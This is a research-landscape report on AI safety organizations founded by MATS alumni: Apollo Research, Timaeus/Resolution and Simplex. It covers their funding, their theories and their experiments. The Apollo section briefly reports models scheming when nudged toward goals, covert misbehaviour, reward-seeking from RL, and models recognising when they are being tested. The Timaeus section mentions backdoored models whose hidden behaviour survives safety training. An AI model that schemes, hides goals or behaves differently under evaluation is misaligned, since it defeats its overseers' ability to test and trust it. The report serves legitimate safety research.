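Apollo still counts as a continuation of the program, but it has dropped interpretability, the part Hubinger thought most necessary for judging alignment. It now relies on evidence from models' behavior, written reasoning and training. Hubinger had suggested using written reasoning in place of interpretability, but Apollo worries that this reasoning will become harder to read and less faithful to what models are doing.

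### From nonprofit to company

Apollo began under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit that held its funds. In its founding announcement, Apollo said it might become a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purposes include a public benefit as well as profit. It said the decision would depend on whether donations ran short and whether it had a product that both made money and improved safety. It was wary of the incentives that selling audits could create. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Manifund, said he would prefer Apollo to remain a nonprofit.

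In mid-2023 Apollo planned to move from a nonprofit to a company within a year, but it did so in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. Apollo raised a first round of investment led by the venture firm 50Y. An outside firm valued the nonprofit's intellectual property, and the new company bought it at that price. Philanthropy still pays for part of the governance and research work.

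To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took the third seat. The board had only three seats at the time, so the other two directors could presumably outvote him.

The company's product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents. One version blocks or redirects unwanted actions, such as leaking passwords or going beyond the assigned task, as they happen. Another analyzes past sessions. Apollo Research said in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it would use what it learned from customers to improve its monitors and would publish findings that AI companies could use for theirs.

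Monitoring fits Apollo's original concern with deception, but it again raises the question of incentives. Apollo is seeking its first customers among leading companies that build or use AI agents, and it may also evaluate some of these companies' models. If so, it could lose a sale over a critical evaluation. It's too early to tell whether this has affected any result.

### From testing models to predicting them

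Apollo first drew wide notice in 2023 with a demonstration for the UK's AI Safety Summit that a language model under pressure can strategically deceive its user. In December 2024 it reported that several leading models could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. In September 2025, working with OpenAI, it found that a training method could greatly reduce covert misbehavior but not eliminate it. In July 2026 it reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, makes models more inclined to seek whatever they predict will earn a reward.

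Hubinger wrote in September 2022 that almost any attempt to demonstrate deceptive alignment at that time would fail. He made an exception for showing that a prompt could lead a model to play an agent with a hidden motive. The 2024 result is closer to this exception than to the stronger cases on his list, because the experimenters gave the models their goals. It did not show that training had given a model hidden goals.

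To study where such goals might come from, both men's organizations built model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the cause. Hubinger worked on two such projects at Anthropic and discussed them in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). Apollo tried to show from start to finish how rewarding a model for results could make it deceptively aligned. Apollo says this project was far too ambitious, and it narrowed the work to a small part of the question.

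In May 2026 Apollo said its main priority had moved from evaluating models for scheming to a "Science of Scheming", the study of whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Evaluations became its second priority because testing current models can't show how the next generation will behave. Apollo is particularly interested in reinforcement learning on long tasks, which it thinks may push models toward subtle deception and rule-breaking.

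The shift continued the program Apollo had inherited, but without the interpretability work. Studying which training methods produce deception was already the fourth of the five steps Apollo had listed in 2023, and Hubinger had asked AI companies to try to predict deceptive alignment as well as look for it.

Models had also become better at recognizing tests. *A Science of Scheming* lists Apollo Research's findings from evaluations of new models. In September 2025, Apollo found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong awareness of being evaluated, and in May 2026 it found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of this awareness it had yet observed. It has also found that models look more aligned when they reason about oversight. Both Hubinger and Apollo had predicted in general terms that capable models would undermine behavioral tests, and this is an early form of the problem.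 It makes good test results harder to trust, though it doesn't show that the models have hidden goals.

### Access to models and the OpenAI pilot

Hubinger's worry about access did not come true at first. OpenAI had Apollo test GPT-4o in 2024, and Anthropic and Meta later brought it in too. Apollo's list has 16 entries up to July 2026: 12 for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. One of the Anthropic entries, for Claude Opus 4.6, records only that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

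These companies usually let Apollo test a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, from near the end of training. By September 2026, Apollo considered this inadequate. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. These risks may also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't judge by testing the model. Apollo concluded that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

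Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). On November 16, Apollo announced a pilot in which six of its people would work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine: whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it happens while OpenAI uses the model internally, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice.

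*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which provide for two public reports. The first will cover training, and the second will cover the other three questions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can publicly explain how any of these limits affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but considered it well short of Altman's pledge.

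Within three weeks, the two sides were disagreeing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterization of the "initial access" the company had intended to give, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Chen's wording leaves room for wider access later, and OpenAI had described its list of materials as covering only the first stage, but Meinke was talking about the whole assessment. Nightingale, a nonprofit safety group, judged that Apollo had too little access to assess the claims it had set out to check. Faisal reported that talks were continuing as of December 5, 2026.

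Hubinger's worry about access has therefore partly come true. Apollo got enough access to run behavioral tests on many of the most advanced models, which was far from certain in 2023. It still lacks secure access to their training and internal use, and it now considers that access necessary. If OpenAI's reading of the scope stands, Apollo can report on part of the training question for one model and will have to list most of the rest as questions it could not assess.

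## Timaeus and the study of how networks develop in training

Jesse Hoogland was at MATS the same winter as Hobbhahn and also had Hubinger as his mentor, in the "Deceptive AI" stream. By June 2023 he was helping run a conference on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models where many parameter settings give the same behavior. In October 2023 he launched Timaeus with Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel to apply that theory to AI safety.

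### From the fellowship to the first agenda

Hoogland had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-technology start-up before he turned to AI safety. According to the MATS profile *Jesse Hoogland*, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training while a fellow in the main winter program (MATS 3.0) and its extension (MATS 3.1). This interest led him to help organize two conferences.

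The first conference was a summit on singular learning theory and alignment, held in Berkeley in June and July 2023. About 40 people came in person and 140 took part online, according to the team's grant proposal on Manifund. The founders began planning Timaeus in June. On July 12, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues published the first statement of the agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023). MATS writes that the two conferences resulted in the agenda, but the second, in Oxford, was planned for that November, after this statement had been published.

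MATS also credits Hoogland with developing the agenda, but his own organization, Timaeus, wrote in its founding announcement that the agenda "was established by Daniel Murfet", a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. According to the grant proposal, Murfet first sketched it in a plan that grew out of metauni, an online learning community he had founded. Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel were the first to explain the theory's potential value to alignment researchers, in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Timaeus's position paper, traces the older mathematics behind the agenda to Sumio Watanabe, who has worked on it for more than two decades.

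Timaeus's version is more believable, since a new organization would normally prefer to credit its own director. Watanabe built the theory, and Murfet saw a use for it in alignment. Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, then a doctoral student at University College London, found an audience for it and helped build an organization around it. Gietelink Oldenziel also co-wrote the July agenda and ran strategy and outreach at Timaeus.

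The team asked for six months of funding to find out whether the agenda was viable. It received $142,000 through Manifund, and the main grantmakers included Hubinger and Ryan Kidd of MATS. Hubinger also became one of two advisers.

### What the agenda proposed

Most interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Hoogland and colleagues proposed watching the parts form during training, as a developmental biologist studies an embryo to understand the adult animal. They expected much of a network's important structure to appear in phase transitions, which are sudden changes in its internal organization. If researchers could detect each transition, they would know when and where to look inside the model. Ideally, they could stop a training run when a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive began to form.

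A commenter on the post added that transitions are the moments that matter most for safety, because people can't extrapolate from a model's earlier changes during them. Between transitions, a model changes slowly enough that anyone watching can see where it is heading.

The agenda required a measure that could detect a transition even when the model's performance hardly changed. The main candidate was the learning coefficient (λ).

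### The learning coefficient

Training adjusts the numbers in a network, called its parameters, to lower its loss, which measures how badly the network predicts. In a singular model such as a neural network, many parameter settings share the lowest loss because some changes to the parameters leave the predictions the same. The loss landscape therefore has flat directions at the bottom.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures this flatness through volume. The parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum fill a certain volume, which shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly, because many nearby settings work almost as well as the best one.

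With a single parameter w, the volume is just a length:

- If the loss is w², it stays below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) and has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

For ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. The w⁴ valley has a much flatter floor, and its coefficient is half as large.

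Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v. If the loss is u² + v², it is low only when both are near zero. The settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is (u + v)², an increase in u can cancel a decrease in v, and the low-loss settings form a strip whose area shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2). λ is then 1/2, the same as for a one-parameter model with loss u².

In a classical statistical model with d parameters, all determined by the data, λ equals d/2. In a singular model it is at most d/2 and often much less, so λ measures complexity without counting parameters the model doesn't effectively use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives Watanabe's result that the expected error on new data after n training examples is about λ/n. Between two models that fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ should therefore generalize better.

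### Why a learner can switch suddenly

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner, which doesn't settle on one setting of the parameters. It spreads probability over all of them and shifts that probability, called the posterior, as data arrive. A region of parameter space attracts more of the posterior if its free energy is lower, and the free energy is approximately

nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss per example at the best point in the region. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes complexity. The first grows in proportion to n, and the second grows much more slowly, so accuracy matters more as data accumulate.

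Suppose a network has a simple solution with L = 0.50 and λ = 10, and a more accurate one with L = 0.45 and λ = 60. With natural logarithms, the free energies are:

| Training examples | Simple solution | Accurate solution | Lower free energy |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 864 | Simple |
| 9,118 | 4,650 | 4,650 | Equal |
| 20,000 | 10,099 | 9,594 | Accurate |

The change is abrupt because the odds between the two regions depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. The odds are even at 9,118 examples and about 85 to 1 in favor of the accurate solution a hundred examples later. This is a phase transition in the theory's sense, and it requires the later solution to have the higher λ, because a solution that was both simpler and more accurate would have had the lower free energy from the start.

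### Estimating the coefficient in a real network

Researchers cannot measure the volume directly in a network with millions of parameters, so they estimate a local coefficient, which describes the landscape around the solution that training reached. Edmund Lau of the University of Melbourne and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2023, and Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) describe it in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*.

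The method starts at the trained parameters and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move toward lower loss, random noise and a pull back toward the starting point. The researchers average the loss over these steps and subtract the loss at the start. They then multiply the difference by the number of examples and an inverse temperature to get the estimate. A higher inverse temperature keeps the steps in regions of lower loss.

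The one-parameter example shows why this works. If nothing else restrains the steps, the average rise in loss times the scaling factor is exactly 1/2 in the w² valley and 1/4 in the w⁴ valley. These are the values of λ found from the intervals above.

Timaeus had worried that large models would need an impractical number of samples. In early 2025, it reported that a few hundred samples often gave consistent results even in large models, which it called "a remarkable empirical fact", and that it had applied the method to models with billions of parameters.

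### The main experiments

Timaeus and its Melbourne collaborators first looked for stages of learning by estimating the local coefficient throughout the training of small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They divided their language model's training into five stages. Early in training, the model learned which words tend to follow which. Later it learned induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the same text. Some boundaries between stages showed up in the coefficient but not in the loss. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues called the evidence for a link between flatness and development "suggestive" in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025).

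In some of these stages the loss barely changed while the coefficient λ fell substantially. The free energy formula alone doesn't explain why the network reached the lower-λ solution late, since a solution with about the same loss and a lower λ would have had lower free energy all along. The delay must come from the path that training took.

A second experiment narrowed the measurement to parts of a network. George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used a transformer with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. They let only one head's parameters vary at a time, or measured the loss on only one kind of text. The resulting "refined" coefficients showed the heads taking on different roles during training. Some induction heads had partly specialized in computer code. They also found a previously unknown circuit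 for recognizing multi-word patterns, which Hoogland discussed with Filan (2024) in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*. The circuit is better evidence for the method than the roles are, since other techniques can also sort heads by role.

The closest test of the trade-off between accuracy and complexity came from Liam Carroll and colleagues in 2025. They trained transformers to do linear regression. Each input contained examples of one linear relationship, and the model had to predict the next value. The researchers varied how many different relationships appeared in the training data:

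- With few relationships, the models memorized them.
- With many, the models learned ridge regression, a general method that also works on relationships they have never seen.
- With an intermediate number, the models learned the general method first and later abandoned it for memorization.

The general method is simple but slightly less accurate on the training data, so the formula predicts the switch in the intermediate case. The estimates also showed that the memorizing solution became more complex as the number of relationships grew, which would explain why models with many relationships never switched to it. The result is also a warning that the solution models settle on later in training, which is more accurate on the training data, can be worse at handling anything new, as it was here.

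These experiments used small models and tasks that the researchers already understood well. They support the theory as an account of how such models learn, but they provide much less evidence about whether it can reveal an unknown and dangerous change in a large model.

### Objections to the approach

In its founding announcement, Timaeus named what it considered the strongest criticism, which was that phase transitions exist but might be too rare to be a useful target. A reader added that researchers often call an S-shaped loss curve a phase transition without showing that it is one in the physicist's sense.

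A member of the team replied that there are two kinds of transition. In a dynamical transition, training stays near one solution for a while and then moves to another. In a Bayesian transition, the posterior jumps from one solution to another as the amount of data grows. The shape of the loss landscape governs both, so a Bayesian transition may underlie a dynamical one. The team had confirmed this in a toy model but conceded that nobody had yet established it for realistic networks.

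Later evidence has partly supported the criticism. In February 2024 Timaeus said it expected enough important structure to form in stages, though not all structure. Later that year, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a second grant proposal from Timaeus, stated that larger models do not go through the sharp transitions seen in small ones. Timaeus still declared the original project a success, arguing that the same theory applied to more gradual stages. That is a weaker claim than the one it had set out to test. In a review of the 2023 agenda, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy considered it one of the most interesting in the field but doubted that phase transitions should be at its center, and would have put generalization there instead.

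A more basic problem is that developers generally train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent, not Bayesian inference. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one set of parameters to lower the loss on a small batch of data. *You Are What You Eat* acknowledges that this often won't find the parameters the posterior favors, but says the theory has still been a useful guide in experiments.

Mathematicians have begun to supply a better answer. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) relates the long-run behavior of gradient descent to the Bayesian posterior, adjusted for how easily training can reach each region. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyzes gradient descent with added noise and very small steps, and finds that it is pulled toward the more singular parts of the set of best solutions. This could explain the stages in which the coefficient falls while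 the loss stays level, although real training uses larger steps and rarely sits exactly at a minimum. On the Bayesian side, the link between the local coefficient and generalization has rested on experiments, without a theoretical guarantee, according to *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026).

The most serious challenge to the experimental work concerns the measurement itself. Ji and colleagues argue that in a large pretrained model, the standard method moves too far from the trained solution. With the usual settings, it changes each parameter by several times its own size and alters the model's predictions, so it no longer describes the solution's neighborhood. With a pull toward the solution strong enough to prevent this, the estimate mostly reflects the pull. Timaeus's finding that a few hundred draws give consistent results does not rule out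 the problem, because a method can make the same error every time.

They also ask whether the coefficient adds anything to the Fisher information, a simpler and much older quantity that describes how sharply the loss curves upward in each direction. The one-parameter example shows how it could. Because w⁴ has no curvature at its lowest point, a count based on curvature treats that direction as completely free and gives it 0, while λ gives it 1/4. Researchers have to check each model to see whether such directions matter in practice.

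Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They used interventions, such as removing a component's output, to identify the circuit responsible for matching brackets. Then they measured the loss landscape around all 144 components at 154 points in training, sampling only parameter settings that preserved the model's predictions. Changes in a component's total curvature tracked changes in its causal importance, with a median correlation of 0.51, but much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A measure closer to λ tracked causal change across components in general, but did not track the growth of a circuit component once it had formed.

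The two ways of describing a network are therefore related, but too loosely for anyone to infer a circuit's development from the landscape. The 0.51 result concerns curvature, so it doesn't support the learning coefficient in particular. It also comes from a single task, choosing the right closing bracket, which Pythia-1B does correctly only about 60% of the time.

Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organization FAR.AI and informally advises Timaeus, raised a broader doubt in 2024. Gleave wrote that earlier elegant theories of neural networks had disappointed, such as the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for very wide networks. Gleave still helped fund the group, expecting it to recognize if its approach reached a dead end and change direction.

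### From reading networks to shaping them

Timaeus changed direction but kept working within the same theory. In April 2026 it listed two main research programs, spectroscopy and patterning, neither of which depends on finding phase transitions.

Spectroscopy measures susceptibilities, which describe how measurements of a model's internals respond to a slight change in the mix of training data. Researchers arrange them in a table, χ, with a row for each measurement and a column for each piece of data. A small change Δh in the data then shifts the measurements by about χΔh. Patterning runs the calculation backward. Researchers choose a shift in the measurements, solve for the change in data that would produce it, and retrain the model on the adjusted mix.

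*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies this to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model can learn to prefer long answers because the better answers it saw happened to be longer. The researchers train one on a public set of answer pairs, each with one answer marked as better, and measure its susceptibilities. They then give some pairs more weight and others less, and train it again. If this method works reliably, it would be the theory's most direct use in safety so far, because AI companies already try to shape their models by choosing training data.

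Timaeus has a mixed record on the applications it promised. In its 2024 proposal, it asked for $670,000 for four safety projects. One would have studied a finding by Hubinger and colleagues, who had trained language models with hidden harmful behavior and found that further safety training could hide the behavior better instead of removing it. Timaeus received $80,680. In August 2026 Hoogland closed the project and reported that the work on Hubinger's finding had turned into the position paper and part of the patterning research. Timaeus had built no detector for hidden behaviors, though other researchers had succeeded with a closely related method. It had not done a project on jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's safety training, and had never published the main work on evaluations.

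### Size, funding and the merger into Resolution

Timaeus started with four people and about $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people and roughly $2.5 million for the year. By April 2026 it had about 20 people, mostly in Berkeley, Melbourne and London. Its funders included the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

In June 2026 Hoogland, Murfet, van Wingerden and another colleague from Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found Resolution, a nonprofit for theoretical and experimental alignment research. Timaeus had merged into Resolution by August. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and plans to automate much of its research. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an initial $108 million, with $52 million more if hiring and computing needs justify it.

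Singular learning theory is now one of several approaches at Resolution. Its founders write that the theory might supply "the knobs", such as when to intervene in training, but not the settings, meaning how the model should behave. For the settings they look to scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Agent foundations researchers have also joined, and one of them writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that joining does not mean endorsing everything else Resolution does.

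Timaeus no longer exists independently after the merger, but recording this as a failure would be misleading. Resolution also counts as an alumni-founded organization, since Hoogland is one of its seven named founders, and it brings the number of identifiable organizations to 17. Its founding is weak evidence about the fellowship, however, because Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, heads the research.

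### A departure from Hubinger's work

The four-point test compares the agenda of July 2023, along with the founding announcement, with what Hubinger had published by then.

Hubinger's problem was deceptive alignment, while Hoogland and colleagues wanted to know how any important structure forms during training, with deceptiveness as one example of what they hoped to catch. Their theory came from Watanabe through Murfet, and Hubinger's posts on detecting deception do not use it. Hubinger had proposed testing models under lax oversight and looking inside them for deception, whereas Timaeus estimated learning coefficients over the course of training and proved theorems about them. Timaeus was a small nonprofit with close ties to a university group.

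The new theory alone makes the agenda a departure. Murfet deserves the credit for inventing the direction, but Hoogland recognized its value early, explained it to others and helped build an organization around it. Even at Timaeus, research scientists reported to Murfet or to the lead of their own project. Hoogland's record is strong evidence of being able to found and run a research organization, and weaker evidence of being able to originate an agenda.

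Timaeus seems to have kept Hubinger's view of what safety researchers would eventually need but looked elsewhere for a way to get it. Its announcement promised "understanding-based evals" seven months after Hubinger had called for understanding-based evaluations. The upper levels of Hubinger's tech tree also require researchers to understand how training produced what they find in a network, which is what Timaeus set out to study.

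### Two founders from one stream

| | Apollo Research | Timaeus |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's interest as a fellow | Interpretability | How AI systems develop in training |
| Source of the main theory | Hubinger's account of deception | Watanabe, through Murfet |
| Colleague who brought a research program | Lee Sharkey | Daniel Murfet |
| Early funding | About $2.2 million | About $0.14 million |
| Hubinger's later role | Funder | Funder and adviser |
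| Relation to Hubinger's work | Continuation | Departure |
| Position in late 2026 | A company, without its interpretability team | Part of Resolution |

Hobbhahn's posts from the fellowship were about interpretability, but Hobbhahn later founded an organization devoted to Hubinger's subject. Hoogland was in a stream named for that subject but moved away from it. Someone guessing from their interests as fellows which of them would continue Hubinger's work could easily have been wrong.

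Hubinger supported both organizations, and the grant to Timaeus suggests that he was willing to back a direction that someone else had devised.

Neither organization grew from a single fellow's idea. Each founder also depended on a colleague, Sharkey or Murfet, whose research program was older than the organization and who supplied much of the technical content that the mentor had not.

Hobbhahn and Hoogland had the same mentor and were in the same cohort, so a difference between mentors cannot explain why one stayed with Hubinger's agenda and the other left. Hoogland had a background in physics, which may have made Murfet's mathematics more attractive to him than to Hobbhahn, who had a doctorate in machine learning. They also met different people, and chance probably played a part.

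One of these two founders left the mentor's line of work, which shows that a mentor's stream can produce people who don't continue it. But two founders are far too few to show how often this happens. Even if they were a random sample of founders, one departure out of two would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 99%. The sample is also not random, because these are the two best-known founders MATS has produced. The comparison leaves out the other fellows in Hubinger's stream, who may have continued the work inside existing institutions or dropped it altogether.

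## Simplex, Leap Labs and other alumni-founded groups

Like Timaeus, Simplex applied an existing mathematical theory from outside AI safety to neural networks. Its theory, computational mechanics, comes from physics and concerns what an observer must keep track of to predict a process as well as possible. Paul Riechers, the MATS alumnus who co-founded Simplex, had worked on computational mechanics since his doctorate, whereas Hoogland learned singular learning theory from others.

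### Riechers, Shai and their two programs

Riechers earned his PhD in theoretical physics at UC Davis, in the group of Jim Crutchfield, who has led the development of computational mechanics. He then spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore. His co-founder, Adam Shai, was a neuroscientist at Stanford who studied how expectations affect vision by training rats. In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), Shai recalled that he came across the theory about eight years earlier but never found a way to use it on brains.

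Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, the co-founder of Timaeus, brought Shai and Riechers together. He had discussed computational mechanics with Shai at an event, and later sent Riechers an unsolicited message saying that it was the answer to AI safety. Riechers was skeptical, because computational mechanics describes systems that change over time and a transformer seemed to have no such dynamics. He changed his mind after thinking about how a transformer's internal state develops as it processes more of a text. By about autumn 2023, he and Shai were working on the idea with Gietelink Oldenziel and the physicist Sarah Marzen.

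Riechers became a MATS fellow at the beginning of 2024, after this work had started. MATS confirms in his profile that he has been both a fellow and a mentor, but does not name his mentor there or in his alumni entry, which sums up his outcome as "Founding Simplex". His dates match the winter 2023–24 cohort. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues list that cohort's mentors, who included Hubinger, Nanda, Hoogland and Murfet, but do not match them to fellows.

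Shai was an affiliate at PIBBSS rather than a fellow, so Simplex counts as alumni-founded because of Riechers. In the forum post that first reported the pair's main result, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai wrote that a Lightspeed Grant had paid for the initial work and that he had continued it at PIBBSS. He told AXRP that PIBBSS had supported both founders in starting Simplex. Simplex existed by June 2024, when the two founders presented it in a seminar at FAR.AI.

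### Beliefs about a hidden source

Suppose a machine prints a 0 or a 1 at every step. It is always in one of two hidden states, and the state affects both what it prints and which state comes next. This machine is a hidden Markov model. An observer who knows how it works but sees only the printed symbols can't be sure which state it is in. The best the observer can do is keep a probability for each state and revise these probabilities, called the observer's belief state, after every symbol.

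The table gives the machine's rules. From state A, for example, it prints 0 and stays in A with probability 0.60.

| Current state | Prints 0, goes to A | Prints 0, goes to B | Prints 1, goes to A | Prints 1, goes to B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The two columns for 0 form a matrix, T(0), and the two columns for 1 form T(1). If the observer's belief is the row of probabilities b and the machine prints x, the new belief is

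b′ = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

The observer multiplies the belief by the matrix for the symbol that appeared, then rescales the result so that it adds up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with 0.5 on each state and sees a 0. The multiplication gives:

- for A, 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325;
- for B, 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.175.

These add up to 0.5, which is the probability the observer had given to seeing a 0. Dividing by it gives a new belief of 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. Repeating the calculation gives the following beliefs:

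| Symbols so far | Belief in A | Belief in B | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The last two rows contain the same symbols in a different order and lead to different predictions, so counting zeros and ones would not be enough.

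With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line between certainty about A and certainty about B. With three, it is a point in a triangle, and with more, a point in the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, called a simplex. Riechers and Shai reasoned that a network trained to predict the next symbol would need to track these beliefs, even though its training data did not include the hidden states. If so, the points should appear inside the network in the arrangement that the update rule predicts.

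### The 2024 experiment

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in a paper with the same title as the forum post. Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and outputs A, B or C. Each symbol squeezes the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and the next symbol squeezes that copy again. The result is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever finer scales.

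The researchers trained a small transformer on Mess3's output and recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers (64 in this network) that a transformer keeps for each position in a text and updates layer by layer. They calculated the correct belief for every input, then used linear regression to look for a plane in the 64-dimensional space where the recorded points lined up with the beliefs. They found one, and it contained the predicted fractal.

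Regression on so many numbers can produce a pattern that isn't really there, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle. The pattern also formed gradually during training.

In Mess3, beliefs and next-symbol probabilities determine each other, so a network that stored only its next prediction would show the same fractal. The researchers therefore used a second source, which prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this source can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The distances between the network's internal points closely matched the distances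 between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31), so the network was keeping information that it would need only for later predictions.

For this second source, the beliefs could be read only from all the layers together, not from any single layer. At a hackathon that Simplex ran with PIBBSS and Apart, a participant built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without a linear representation of beliefs. The theory alone therefore does not guarantee that training produces such a representation, and the evidence that it does is experimental. The 2024 paper also did not test whether the network used the beliefs to make its predictions.

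### From toy sources to language models

The update rule works through a text one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from all earlier positions at once. In 2025, Simplex's researchers worked out which approximate beliefs attention could compute without updating symbol by symbol. In a network trained on Mess3, the activity just after the first attention step roughly matched this approximation, and the next step brought it closer to the full fractal.

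Size was a bigger problem. Shai told AXRP that the hidden structure behind all the text on the internet is far too large to fit in the residual stream of even the biggest model, so models must compress it. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested one way they might do this in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). They built a source from five independent parts, each with the equivalent of three hidden states, and merged the five outputs into a single symbol so that nothing in the data marked the parts. Representing a belief about all 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states takes 242 dimensions, while representing a separate belief about each part takes two dimensions per part, or 10 in total.

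The trained networks used about 10 dimensions, even when they had room for all 242. Keeping a separate belief about each part loses no accuracy when the parts are independent once the output is known. When the researchers linked the parts so that separate beliefs were less accurate, the networks still started with separate beliefs and only gradually added dimensions. This makes it more plausible that large models hold compressed beliefs of this kind, although natural language has no predefined list of parts.

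Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the approach to parts that react to each other. These parts, called "agents", are simple automata that take each other's output as input. Transformers trained on the joint output kept a separate belief about each agent. When the researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with one from a different sequence, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. This kind of steering was not effective for some other pairs of agents. Riechers had told AXRP in 2024 that he wanted to study interacting agents but had no time for it. The four lead researchers work outside Simplex, but two of them, Fernando Rosas and Alexander Boyd, also co-wrote Simplex's paper on factored representations, so this is not independent confirmation.

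All these networks learned only from artificial sources. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary open language models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave each model 20,000 letters from a hidden source, with no explanation, so it had to infer the pattern from the letters alone. They repeated this for 40 sources, 30 of them newly designed so that the models were unlikely to have encountered them in training. In the last quarter of each sequence, a linear probe could recover the correct beliefs from the models' activity, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the source and the model.

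Balcells and colleagues also replaced the beliefs inside the models. The predictions shifted to fit the inserted belief, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is evidence that the models use the information, something the 2024 experiment could not show.

These results warrant caution, partly because the researchers chose sources that the models could predict well. Probes also did surprisingly well on sequences with little or no long-range structure, so some of the high R² values reflect how easy it is to fit a few numbers from several thousand. The models' predictions were usually only as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last few letters, typically three to five for Qwen3.5-9B, the model the researchers studied most closely. The models seem to hold more information about the source than they use in their output.

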